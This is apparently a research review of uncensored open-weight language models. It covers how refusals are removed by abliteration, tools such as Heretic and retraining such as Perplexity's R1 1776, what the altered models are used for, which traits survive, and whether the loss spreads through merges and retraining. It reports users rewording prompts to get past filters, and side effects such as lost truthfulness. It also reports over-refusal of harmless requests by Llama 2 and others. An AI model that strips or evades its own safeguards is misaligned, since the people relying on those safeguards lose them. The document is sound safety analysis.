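Hosting matters because it brings uncensored models to people who would never install one. In October 2025, only one of OpenRouter's 529 models was uncensored, and Sokhansanj concluded from this that cloud hosting of such models was rare. But the 52 web applications show that hosting was more common in 2025 than OpenRouter's catalogue suggests, because the companies behind them ran models under their own brands. Venice now offers 144 models, at least five of them uncensored, counting two that make images. The two catalogues are not directly comparable, since Venice advertises uncensored models and OpenRouter is a general marketplace. Unlike in 2025, a programmer can now rent a general-purpose uncensored model from a specialist company, much as they would rent an ordinary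 one.

### What people use the models for

Nobody can observe what people do with a model at home, so the evidence comes from what makers advertise, what programmers build and what users admit to.

Makers of uncensored models advertise sex and fiction much more than crime. Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions of the 11,598 models on their list for words indicating a purpose. The most common was general uncensored content, with 5,056 models, followed by erotic role-play, with 3,446. Only 413 descriptions (3.6 percent) mentioned offensive cybersecurity. A model could fall into several categories. The list includes repackaged copies, so models that redistributors copied often count for more, which makes the figures a slightly better guide to demand than a count of originals alone. The figures are still a poor guide to misuse, because a fraudster can use a general-purpose model and its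 maker need not mention fraud.

Programmers' projects are more varied. 10a Labs classed 37 percent as general chatbots, 16 percent as cybersecurity tools and 16 percent as document-processing tools. It also found nine projects devoted to generating malware. Someone who builds a document tool probably cares more about running the model privately than about refusals, although a tool that refused to summarise a police report would frustrate its users.

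GPT-5's classification of 25 percent of the projects as malicious is uncertain, partly because no human checked it. The definition of malicious covers hacking and fraud, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include a good deal of legal erotica. GPT-5 classed the other 75 percent as ambiguous and none as benign, not even the document tools, so its classification is probably harsh.

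When people did the sorting, they found a much smaller malicious share. Two security professionals read through 1,045 GitHub projects for Lin and colleagues and identified 229 that used a model on the study's list. They judged 14 of these malicious, or 6 percent, and most of the rest benign. Thirteen of the 14 were for erotic role-play or storytelling, and the other was a chatbot that imitates Hitler. None was a hacking tool. Part of the gap between 6 and 25 percent may be real, since 10a Labs searched more widely and eight months later. Lin and colleagues also counted projects built on unaltered base models, and the developers of those projects were less likely to want something harmful. The true share could be anywhere between the two figures, and both depend heavily on whether erotica counts as malicious.

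Web services look worse, with 43 of the 52 offering something that Lin and colleagues call malicious, including erotic role-play on 37 and help with hacking or malicious code on 10. But the researchers searched for services advertised as uncensored and included two directories of erotic chatbots, so these proportions reflect where they looked. Erotic role-play can also be harmful. Users of Muah.AI shared prompts involving child sexual abuse, and when the company began to remove them, some users reworded theirs to get past the rules.

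Criminals use these models. Lin and colleagues found 32 posts about uncensored models on three underground forums. Most advertised a service, and the rest mainly gave advice on building one. According to NPR, the security company Alice found a cybercrime forum user who wanted help with scam calls and was referred to Heretic. The article also mentions people on X who said they had used altered models to make pornography. These anecdotes are evidence that such uses exist, but not of how common they are, and criminals have more reason than novelists to hide how they use the models.

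### Hobbyists' wishes, lower effort and commerce

The number of new models probably jumped after November 2025 mostly because they became easier to make. The alternative is that demand happened to rise sharply in the same few weeks, and that new producers met it mostly with Heretic, a tool that had just come out. Heretic raised the rate at which people edit models that refuse requests, which the Price equation counts as transmission change, but it did not by itself make anyone prefer the edited models.

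The number of models is also a poor measure of what Heretic did for users. One good uncensored version of a new release is enough for everyone who wants one, and a tenth mainly gives them a choice of producers. Speed may matter more. Weidmann says he removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. If somebody does this for every major release, users rarely have to choose between a new model that refuses and an older one that does not, which removes a good reason for staying with an original.

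Hobbyists' wishes explain why anyone bothers with uncensored models. They also explain more of the growth in applications, which began before Heretic and required programmers to choose an uncensored model when the originals were just as easy to install. But many people seem to want uncensored models only weakly. Roughly 415 accounts began to publish them once the work took minutes, and most of their owners had presumably not wanted to do it enough to learn the older methods. Many of the programmers who used Dolphin took the most readily available uncensored model. This fits the tool view better than the erosion view, because if many people strongly disliked refusals, they would have put up with more trouble to avoid them.

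Companies account for little of the measured growth. The model that Venice commissioned makes up less than 1 percent of the repackaged copies, and Venice's model and service together appear in under 5 percent of the GitHub projects. Companies have mostly used models that hobbyists made, often without permission. Nearly half of the 52 web applications used models whose licences forbid commercial use. However, counts of models and projects understate commerce, because a company can serve thousands of customers from one copy. A hobbyist who publishes a model that nobody uses loses only a little time, whereas Venice and Abliteration.ai have to keep paying for servers. If such companies are still in business in a few years, that will be better evidence of lasting demand than more uploads would be.

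## Which trained-in traits are removed and which remain

Developers train models to refuse some requests, but also to follow instructions, admit uncertainty, correct popular mistakes and avoid stereotypes. Some also train them to repeat a government's version of events. Someone who downloads an uncensored model may want all of these traits removed or only the refusals. The erosion view predicts that other safety traits will also be removed if they get in users' way, while the tool view predicts that most of them will remain.

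### Refusal and moral understanding

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that removing refusal from a model leaves most of its other abilities intact. Users can therefore choose the uncensored copy without giving up much else.

If a model's refusals depend on its grasp of right and wrong, removing them could damage that grasp too. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) looked for this dependence in four open-weight chat models. The developer of one of them, OLMo-3, has published copies from many stages of training, which show when each trait forms. OLMo-3's internal representation of moral content was almost complete by the end of pre-training, and later training shifted it once without rebuilding it. The part that produces refusals formed mostly in post-training, with only a weak precursor in the base model. Removing that part cut refusals in the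 test from 25 percent to zero, while the score for moral judgement hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75).

An uncensored copy of OLMo-3 would therefore presumably still judge a scam to be wrong, but would write it anyway.

Removing refusals may affect models differently. In OLMo-3, refusals depended on whether a request looked harmful and on little else in the model's moral understanding, though this result comes from only 42 matched pairs of requests. In Llama, refusals seemed to draw on a broader range of moral content, and the result for Qwen was unclear. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) compared small models with their abliterated copies on reasoning, everyday moral questions and recognising harm. The Llama-based copies held up better than the Qwen-based ones, although the broader moral content behind Llama's refusals might suggest that removing them would do more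 damage. The Llama-based copies could also restore some of their safeguards by criticising their own answers, so the knowledge behind those safeguards must have survived.

### What altered models still decline

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* provides the broadest measure of how much refusal disappears. In its test, 20 altered models complied on average with 80.0 percent of unsafe prompts, and five unaltered ones with 19.2 percent. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the prompts, and Sokhansanj edited them by hand. The prompts were requests for help with crime, stereotypes about groups, political and historical falsehoods, and things that EU or Chinese rules forbid. All but three were plain requests, with no attempt to trick the model. Sokhansanj avoided the standard public test sets because producers might have used them to make uncensored models.

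GPT-5 sorted the answers into six categories. Sokhansanj labelled 300 of the answers himself, and GPT-5 chose the same category for 99.3 percent of them. The two agreed 99.7 percent of the time on whether the model had complied. A second reader might have disagreed with some of the labels, since only one person made them. But Claude 4.5 Sonnet also matched his compliance labels for 97.3 percent of the answers, which suggests that the main result does not depend on using GPT-5 as the judge.

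The difference between altered and unaltered models was especially large on requests for phishing scripts and similar material, where compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75 percent.

The overall figures are averages for two groups, and most of the altered models were tested without their originals. The unaltered average depends heavily on one small DeepSeek model that complied with 39 percent of the prompts, and would be about 14 percent without it. Some prompts are unsafe only under Chinese regulations. One asked for a post questioning the Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution, which most people outside China would want a model to write.

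A fifth of the requests to altered models still failed. About a sixth of these failures were broken answers (2.6 percent of the altered models' answers were nonsense and 0.6 percent were errors), and the rest were refusals or evasions. Compliance varied widely among the altered models, with a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points, and the copies based on Llama were among the least compliant. How the developer trained the original model seems to affect compliance. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), which tested models before and after abliteration, found that refusals survived best where pre-training had included safety material, such as examples of refusing.

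The altered models complied least often with prompts for biased content, and compliance rose less for these prompts than for any other kind. Sokhansanj suggests that people who retrain models concentrate on removing other sorts of refusal. This can explain only part of the result, because 15 of the 20 models have "abliterated" in their names, and abliteration does not involve retraining a model on chosen answers (though a few of the 15 had retraining as well). Some of the non-compliant answers may also have been corrections, because several of the bias prompts assume something false about women or an ethnic group. An answer that pointed this out would be accurate but would count as non-compliant. Someone would have to read the answers to tell the corrections from the refusals.

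### Altered models in the terrorism pilot

Tech Against Terrorism's pilot graded answers from 27 models, including two altered models that anyone could download from mainstream sharing sites. Those two complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. Both rates are higher than the average in Sokhansanj's test, but two models are too few to tell whether refusals of terrorism-related requests are easier to remove than other refusals.

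Across the whole group, the models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security and planning, perhaps because developers had prepared mainly for the obvious questions. An uncensored copy therefore makes much more difference to someone asking about explosives than to someone asking how to avoid detection, whom the original would often have helped.

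In 15 percent of all answers, the model warned that the request was dangerous and then supplied what the user had asked for. So a model can keep its warnings without withholding anything. Such a warning does very little to help prevent an attack, and it is a minor annoyance to the user. The pilot did not test whether people prefer altered models that leave it out.

The compliance rates of the two altered models also don't measure how useful their answers were. Tech Against Terrorism had software run equivalent web searches for each request and graded how far the model's answer went beyond the results. About a third of the answers passed this test.

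The pilot's figures probably overstate the gap between altered and unaltered models. Each test was a single question, so nobody reworded a request after a refusal, as users often do. Rewording would raise compliance among the unaltered models, but it couldn't raise it for a model that already complies with everything. The pilot also covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, and it is hard to say how the other 126 would change the results.

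### Losses that nobody asked for

All 50 of Sokhansanj's prompts were unsafe and none measured ordinary work, so the small number of broken answers can't establish his inference that people can get compliance without giving up ability. An independent experiment did measure ability on ordinary tasks, by giving the same two multiple-choice tests to Qwen3.5-27B and to Huihui's abliterated version, which is one of the most downloaded models of its kind. MMLU covers academic subjects such as mathematics, history and medicine. TruthfulQA asks questions that many people get wrong, for example whether juice fasts detoxify the body.

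| Test | Original | Abliterated copy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all subjects | 84.44% | 83.78% | −0.66 |
| MMLU, humanities | 78.47% | 77.05% | −1.42 |
| TruthfulQA, how often the true answer ranks first | 40.27% | 34.52% | −5.75 |
| TruthfulQA, probability given to true answers | 58.25% | 51.39% | −6.87 |

The overall loss on MMLU is small enough to be chance. The loss on TruthfulQA is less likely to be chance, because the altered copy ranked the true answer first on about 47 fewer of the test's 817 questions. Arditi and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in the models they tested. Some TruthfulQA questions may resemble the ones that models refuse, so the alteration affects both. Or removing refusals may make a model more agreeable, and so more inclined towards popular beliefs. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

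It also covers one model, whose producer describes the method used as crude. A more careful version of the same model might lose less. Both tests score the probabilities the model assigns to ready-made options, so they don't show whether its written answers contain more falsehoods.

Users are unlikely to have wanted this loss of truthfulness, and most would never detect it. A user who tests two models on separate sets of questions needs about ten unsafe prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap in compliance as large as the one in Sokhansanj's test, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Under the same conditions, detecting a fall from 40.27 to 34.52 percent on questions like those in TruthfulQA takes about 1,100 questions per model. Asking both models the same questions would reduce that number, but probably not to one a casual user would attempt. Users can therefore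 select strongly against refusals but hardly at all for truthfulness. If altered copies become common, a loss of truthfulness can spread with them even though nobody prefers it.

Judgement can also change unnoticed. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this in his simulated investment fund. Two original models and their abliterated copies predicted whether each of 60 Polish shares would rise or fall over the following week. For each decision, all four models read the same analysts' notes and debate. With five attempts at each prediction over 18 weeks, they made 21,600 decisions. The task gave the models nothing to refuse, and the originals never refused, so any change in the copies was a side effect.

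The abliterated copies predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Google's Gemma and 7.4 for Alibaba's Qwen. Each copy was given the same material as its original and predicted a rise more often even in weeks when the market fell, so a rising market can't explain the difference. Better forecasting can't explain it either, because none of the four models showed any skill at prediction.

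Fafuła also had each model write a sentence of doubt about its own decision. The uncensored copies used fewer words that express uncertainty, with the rate falling from 3.68 to 2.73 per 100 words for Gemma and from 3.46 to 1.29 for Qwen. But the numerical confidence they reported fell very slightly for Gemma and rose by 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 1 for Qwen, so removing refusals does not consistently make a model bolder.

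The finding about optimism is the most reliable, because Fafuła predicted it publicly before collecting the data. He chose the final list of uncertainty words only after collecting the data, so the result about doubt is more tentative. All the results come from one task, in Polish, with copies from a single producer, again Huihui. He also discarded a full set of results because one altered model came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions. An ordinary user who downloaded that model would have had the same problem, and would probably have blamed any odd behaviour on the removal of refusals.

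These shifts may be harmless for some users, such as a novelist working with an optimistic model. Someone who asks the same model whether to put their savings into a single share is worse off, and has no reason to suspect that changing the model's refusals also affected its financial advice.

The effect on vulnerable people could be more serious, but apparently no one has published a test of it. Besides refusing, developers' models may respond to someone in distress by answering part of a question, changing the subject or referring the person to a helpline. Nobody appears to have measured whether altered copies still do these things. Fafuła thinks the optimism he found could be part of a broader shift towards agreeableness, and an agreeable model is bad for someone with a dangerous idea. A useful test would give originals and altered copies the same long conversations with a simulated person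 in crisis, and have clinicians grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

### R1 1776 and political censorship

With R1 1776, Perplexity tried to remove a different trait, DeepSeek-R1's political censorship. Besides refusing some sensitive questions, DeepSeek-R1 censors the answers it does give. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the reasoning DeepSeek-R1 writes before answering with the answers, for the 99 topics it censored most often. For nearly all of them, words connected with the topic appeared more often in the reasoning than in the answer. Reasoning is often longer than the answer that follows it, which would by itself produce some of this difference. But if the pattern is real, removing refusals would not end the censorship, because the model could still leave information out of its answers.

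Perplexity therefore retrained the model. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored subjects and collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. It then trained the model on factual answers, which included written-out reasoning like DeepSeek-R1's own, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*. Perplexity did not disclose where the answers came from. This matters mainly because the company supplied new answers about Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre as well as removing refusals. Readers therefore have to trust its judgement about what is factual, much as Hartford's readers had to trust his judgement about which answers were biased.

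Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 examples, with human annotators among the judges, and reported that the censorship was gone and that the model reasoned as well as before. eWeek reports that when asked about Taiwan and the chipmaker Nvidia, DeepSeek-R1 restated China's claim to the island and avoided any financial forecast, while R1 1776 gave a detailed analysis that included the risk of Chinese retaliation against American companies. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of DeepSeek-R1's censorship, repeats Perplexity's favourable results. No one seems to have tested R1 1776 itself independently, so the claim that it lost nothing else comes only from Perplexity. The results also don't show whether R1 1776 still refuses to help with crime. Perplexity did not set out to change that, though retraining can weaken such refusals by accident.

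Ordinary uncensoring affects political refusals too. Two of Sokhansanj's 20 altered models were based on DeepSeek models, and these two complied with 74 percent of the prompts about Chinese rules but only 50 percent of the general ones. Two models are a small sample, and some of the prompts about Chinese rules concerned hacking or fraud. A judge that checks only for compliance could also miss answers that comply but leave out the sensitive part.

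Models from outside China also refuse political requests. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticising governments around the world. On average, the models refused 14 percent of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34 percent about countries that restrict it. The Board sent its requests from Australia, where the law hardly required these refusals. A dissident in exile would have good reason to want a model without them, but would gain nothing from a model that also helps with phishing.

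### What demand acts against

People who uncensor models deliberately remove the tendency to withhold answers, whether the developer trained it in for reasons of safety, politics or commercial caution. They mostly try to keep the model's knowledge and skill. Producers advertise abliteration as changing only refusals, and Perplexity reported that R1 1776 still reasoned well, which suggests that their users care about the rest of the model. Demand for removing refusals is also selective when someone is accountable for the product. Abliteration.ai, for example, chose to keep refusing requests for descriptions of child sexual abuse.

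Safety training can make a model more truthful and less prone to stereotypes, and there is little sign that people choose altered copies to get rid of these traits. "Selection against safety training" is therefore too broad a description of what users want. The altered models still tend to avoid producing biased content, which suggests that some of what developers intended survives even when nobody tries to preserve it.

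The phrase "selects against safety training" is also too narrow, because users reject some traits unrelated to safety. Those who chose R1 1776 over DeepSeek-R1 were rejecting a government's control over what a model may discuss. If that counts as erosion of safety training, so does any correction of a developer's bias, and the claim that demand erodes safety training gives much less reason for concern. It would be more accurate to say that users select against developers' control over which requests a model will answer. This control protects the public in some cases and only the developer or a government in others.

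The tool view's and the user-control view's predictions about which traits disappear fit users' aims best. But the tool view also implies that people lose only the traits they find unhelpful, which is inconsistent with the accidental losses of truthfulness and caution. Users rarely notice these losses and so cannot easily correct them. The erosion view would gain support if producers began to advertise models that express less doubt or never contradict the user, and if people then downloaded those models more than other uncensored versions of the same original model.

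## Whether the loss is passed on to later models

The erosion view predicts that the loss of refusals builds up and reaches developers' new releases, while the tool view predicts that it stays among the altered model's descendants. According to *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a change in one model can reach later ones if it survives further training, if people merge the model with others, or if someone trains a new model on text the first one generated. People further train uncensored models, merge them, and train new models on their output, but the lack of refusals doesn't always survive.

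### Copying, merging and retraining

In the data from 10a Labs, repackaged copies far outnumber merges, so most descendants within one release are copies. Uncensored models have an average of 2.4 copies each, but the number varies widely, and the average would be 1.9 without Huihui's models.

Compression barely affects whether a model refuses. Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful prompts each to 12 compressed copies and to the models they came from. The copies answered 68.1 percent of the prompts without a recognisable refusal, compared with 71.9 percent before compression, a gap that chance could easily produce. (The full list of 11,598 models is no use for this question, because the classifier partly inferred that a model was uncensored from its ancestry.)

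Merging is less predictable. In the same test, 12 merged models answered 65.8 percent of the prompts, and their source models answered 62.5 percent. Because the source models already answered most requests, this result is little evidence of what happens when someone merges an uncensored model with one that refuses. One merged model answered 58 percent, while its two source models answered 85 and 47 percent. If this is typical, merging spreads the loss of refusals to more models, but each merged model inherits only part of it.

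Other studies found that one model can dominate a merge. *AlignMerge* (2025) reports a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues, in which a single badly behaved model could determine how safe the merged model was while hardly changing the merged model's scores on ordinary tasks. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a small Gemma model to recognise harmful prompts and another to refuse them, then merged the two by four methods. Refusal carried over every time, but the ability to recognise harmful prompts was mostly lost. The paper attributes this to the refusal training, which changed the parameters four to five times as much as the recognition training did. The trait that survives a merge may therefore be the one whose training changed the parameters more, whether or not it makes the model safer.

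A model can also lose its refusals in a merge that includes no uncensored model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged safety-trained Gemma and Qwen models with their own base models in varying proportions. As the base model's share increased, scores on a test of toxic text fell to about the base model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed nearly flat, which fits the earlier point that this knowledge comes from pre-training.

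Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on retraining in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*. They abliterated five models and then trained the uncensored copies further, as an ordinary user might, without trying to restore refusals. Some copies underwent supervised retraining, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Others underwent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model scores the answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful prompts that each version refused.

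| Model | Original | Uncensored copy | Copy after supervised retraining | Copy after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 |
| SOLAR (10.7B) | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 |
| Mean | 90 | 6 | 61 | 7 |

After supervised retraining, the copies regained about two-thirds of the lost refusals on average, and SOLAR regained all of them, although only about one in a thousand training examples was a refusal. Retraining barely changed the parameters that abliteration had altered, so refusals returned even though the edit remained.

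RLHF restored almost nothing, although the scoring model gave harmful answers low marks. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so Glass and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to the training method. They think the result depends on how strongly the training pushes against the edit. To check this, they edited the models to give shorter answers, a trait that few of the training examples opposed. After supervised retraining, the three Llama models kept their short answers, but Qwen3 lost most of the change and SOLAR lost all of it. So the refusals in the data are probably only part of the explanation.

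If their explanation is broadly right, an uncensored model is more likely to stay uncensored after retraining when the person retraining it wants that. Someone making a role-play model will usually choose training data without refusals, and Lin and colleagues identified 161 datasets from which people had removed refusals. A company that retrains the same model on a general collection of chatbot answers may bring many refusals back without noticing.

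### Family trees of 1.86 million models

Many derivatives have their own derivatives, so refusals could in principle disappear gradually over several generations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) claims that, with each generation, the models people use drift further from the model the developer tested. The best data on such generations come from *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), which traced descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The study examined traits including a model's licence, languages, task (such as translation or writing text) and length of documentation, but it did not measure refusal.

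Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model that a new one came from, and Laufer and colleagues joined these records into family trees. For their comparison of relatives they used only retrained models. They left out merges, which have more than one parent, and compressed copies, which rarely have descendants. They then compared the descriptive labels that Hugging Face stores for each model. Each model's labels become a list of numbers, $v$, which records how often each term appears and gives rare terms more weight. The similarity of two models is

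$$\frac{v_1 \cdot v_2}{\lVert v_1\rVert\,\lVert v_2\rVert},$$

which is 1 if their labels contain the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share none.

Models from the same family were much more alike than models picked at random, as we would expect if traits are inherited. But two models retrained from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random changes would not produce this. Suppose, for illustration, a parent has ten traits and each of its two children changes two of them at random. Each child shares eight traits with the parent, but the children usually share only six or seven with each other because they have changed different traits. If both children change the same two traits in the same way, they still share eight with the parent but all ten with each other. Laufer and colleagues therefore conclude that the changes are frequent and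 mostly go in the same direction.

Laufer and colleagues found that about 15 percent of the 320,065 derivatives with a recorded licence had a different licence from their parent. Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones or to "copyleft" licences, which require derivatives to stay equally open. Google's licence for Gemma, for instance, restricts sexual uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same terms. Gemma derivatives that changed licence most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, permissive licences without these restrictions. Laufer and colleagues take this to mean that a preference for openness outweighs fear of legal enforcement.

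Carelessness could produce the same pattern. About 30 percent of derivatives have documentation labelled as automatically generated, and someone who uploads a model in a hurry may pick a familiar licence without reading the original. Sibling models may also look alike partly because the same software filled in their labels.

The licence data are still a useful comparison for refusals, because derivatives often drop licence terms, which, like refusals, can carry a developer's restrictions on use. Uncensored copies of one original would also fit the sibling pattern, since they differ from their parent in the same way. But the study can't confirm this, because a model's labels don't show how often it refuses. A researcher could test this by sampling random parent-and-child pairs from these trees and giving every model the same harmful prompts.

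The trees do help test the claim about widening drift, because they show how many generations there usually are. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 parent-and-child pairs linked by retraining, but only 40,922 lines that reached a grandchild. About four in five retrained models therefore had no recorded grandparent. A few families reached nearly 40 generations, and some links are missing because uploaders didn't record them. Even so, most derivatives seem too close to an original for a gradual loss over many generations to matter much. The labels do become less similar with each generation, but refusals don't necessarily decline too, since Glass and colleagues found that one more round of ordinary retraining could restore them.

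### Refusals lost by accident

Retraining can also weaken refusals unintentionally. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) credits Qi and colleagues with first showing this in 2023. Qi's team retrained a leading model on a standard collection of instructions that contained no harmful examples, and the model then complied with more harmful requests. Researchers have since found the same effect in several families of open-weight models.

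Retraining a model on school mathematics can make it less safe, even though people who do this are not seeking help with crime. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion both became substantially less safe after retraining on a collection of mathematics problems. Retraining on harmful material reduced safety more.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, looked for the same losses outside the laboratory, in models that people had published. They compared derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, with Llama's safety-trained version. Their safety score combines five tests of harmful requests and attempts to trick the model.

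| Model | Change in safety score (points) |
|---|---|
| Meta's own base model | −17.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 |
| Abliterated copy | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.1 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 |
| Mean | −4.9 |

The mean overstates how much safety people remove by accident. It includes Meta's own base model, which never went through the later training and so had no safety training to lose. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points, and about two-thirds of that comes from Aegis-SFT-DPO. If we also exclude that model and the abliterated copy, the remaining five lost only 1.1 points on average, and one of them became safer. Han and Takahashi found no average loss of safety among the derivatives of a small Qwen model.

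Surprisingly, the abliterated copy lost less safety than four of the other derivatives did. It also refused slightly more harmless requests than Meta's version, though people want an uncensored model to refuse fewer. The edit probably had little effect on this copy, so a model's name is not reliable evidence of what it inherited or lost.

Han and Takahashi chose well-documented derivatives rather than a random sample, and deliberately included some that people had made unsafe. A single retrained model can also give a misleading result. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) argues that a reliable estimate requires several rounds of retraining and testing. The average accidental loss among published models may therefore be larger or smaller than 1.1 points, and the loss probably depends on the model and the training data.

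Accidental loss is still a serious alternative explanation to user demand, because ordinary retraining is so common. Laufer and colleagues recorded 191,072 retraining links by 2025, while 10a Labs had found only 3,471 directly uncensored models by March 2026. Many of the retrained models are image generators or other systems that never refused anything, so the ratio of relevant retrained models to uncensored ones is lower than these counts suggest. If a survey found that derivatives refuse less than their parents, that alone would not show that users wanted this, because deliberate edits and accidents both count as transmission change in the Price equation. To tell them apart, we need to know why people retrained each model.

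### Starting again with each release

Developers give each new release fresh safety training instead of building it from uncensored copies of the last one. Even if half the users of one release switched to uncensored copies, the official version of the next would still refuse harmful requests at launch.

Hobbyists can't easily transfer the change by merging either. Ordinary merging methods combine corresponding parameters, so they don't work between models with different designs. An uncensored copy of an old Llama model is little help to someone who wants an uncensored version of a new Qwen model.

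According to 10a Labs, models of Chinese origin rose from 1 percent of new uncensored uploads in the first quarter of 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, mostly because of Alibaba's Qwen. These newer models were not derived from the uncensored Llama models of 2024, so producers had to start with the versions Alibaba had published and remove the refusals again.

Producers do keep their skill, datasets and software from one model to the next. With a program like Heretic, removing the refusals again takes little effort, and users may hardly notice that it had to be redone. But the need to redo it matters for the erosion view, because if producers stopped, the next generation of models would refuse about as much as the developers intended. Each release also gives developers another chance to train refusals that are harder to remove.

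A simple model shows what a lasting loss would require. Let $r_n$ be the share of harmful requests that a developer's $n$th release refuses, and $s_n$ the uncensored share of that release's downloads. If the developer relaxes its policy in proportion to that share,

$$r_{n+1} = r_n - k\,s_n,$$

where $k$ measures how strongly the developer responds. If $k$ is zero, demand can be as strong as you like and the next release will refuse just as much. If $k$ is 0.1 and uncensored copies make up 5 percent of downloads (both numbers are invented), refusals fall by half a percentage point per release, so even ten releases would make little difference. A much larger $k$ would be worrying. Developers' decisions need not follow such a neat rule, but the loss can build up across releases only if something links uncensored copies to what developers do next.

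### Uncensored models' answers as training data

Some of the text that uncensored models produce could end up in the training data for new models. This could pass on the loss even if no developer changes its mind about safety training.

This already happens among hobbyists. Lin and colleagues identified 398 toxic datasets. Language models had generated 55 of them, and the makers of 11 credited an uncensored model. Retraining a model on one of those 11 passes on some of the uncensored model's behaviour, even if the two models share no parameters.

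The loss is much less likely to reach the major developers' models. These developers choose their safety-training examples deliberately and have little reason to train a model to imitate a collection of racist answers. They might use such a collection to train a filter that recognises racist answers, and the uncensored model would then have helped make a later system stricter. Text from uncensored models could also enter pre-training through the open web, but base models already learn from plenty of human-written erotica and hate speech, and developers add refusals after that stage.

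If anything, there is better evidence that later models pick up refusals from earlier ones. Hartford complained that early open-weight chat models such as Vicuna had learned to refuse from ChatGPT's answers. In the experiment by Glass and colleagues, training restored most of the refusals that abliteration had removed, possibly in part because roughly one training example in a thousand was a refusal. Popular chatbots presumably produce far more text than uncensored models, and some of that text contains refusals. A model trained on AI-generated answers that haven't been carefully filtered may therefore be more likely to pick up another model's refusals than to lose its own.

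### Whether developers have given way

Demand could also affect new releases if developers noticed it and changed their policies. For example, in November 2022 Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0 after using an automatic filter to remove sexual images from its training data. Users complained that it was worse at drawing people, among other things, and many stayed with version 1.5. About two weeks later the company released version 2.1. It said the filter had removed many ordinary pictures of people, so it had loosened the filter while still excluding most adult content.

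This is probably the clearest case of users, many of them hobbyists, getting a developer to change its safety measures. Stability AI also had a commercial reason to act, since an image generator that draws people badly is hard to sell. The company was correcting a filter that had removed too much, and it didn't accept the demand for sexual images. Its restrictions also didn't steadily weaken afterward. When Stable Diffusion 3 Medium appeared in 2024, users again complained about distorted bodies and blamed the filtering.

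Meta made a similar correction to its language models. Llama 2's chat version, released in July 2023, was notorious for refusing harmless requests. When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, it said that better post-training had substantially reduced false refusals, and it credited feedback from developers who built software on its models. Most of these developers paid Meta nothing for the model, but Meta wanted them to choose Llama over its competitors, so they could influence it much like customers. The labelling study described earlier, which was independent of Meta, also found that a Llama 3 model refused less often than a larger Llama 2 model when asked to judge whether a text was offensive.

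Uncensored copies of Llama 2 may have added to the pressure on Meta, since they were evidence that people disliked the model's refusals. But Meta could have learned the same thing from complaints alone. Meta's stated aim was also much narrower than what uncensored models offer. A developer whose models stop refusing harmless questions may even reduce demand for uncensored copies.

The erosion view is right only if Meta also relaxed its refusals of harmful requests. The test by Glass and colleagues is some evidence against this, because the unaltered Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 models refused 98, 96 and 97 percent of the harmful prompts. These three releases span only about five months, and the test didn't include Llama 2, so a slower decline is still possible. But uncensored copies of Llama were already common by then, and Meta still released models that refused nearly every plainly harmful request.

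In August 2025 Nous Research, a company that grew out of the hobbyist community, released Hermes 4, a family of models it had trained to refuse less than the leading chatbots. Nous tested them on its own collection of commonly refused requests, also called RefusalBench but unrelated to the biology study of that name. Hermes 4 answered more of these requests than any of the well-known models Nous compared it with. For a few categories, including harm to children and self-harm, Nous counted a refusal as the right response.

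Nous relaxed its refusals mainly because it believes a model should follow its user's values instead of its maker's, which is close to Hartford's argument. Investors have backed the company, so it presumably expects to find customers too. Nous is better described as hobbyists who became developers than as a strict developer that gave in to demand. This is another way for hobbyists' preferences to reach new releases. Nous has limited influence because it depends on larger developers. It built the largest Hermes 4 models on Meta's Llama 3.1, and Meta's own versions kept their safety training.

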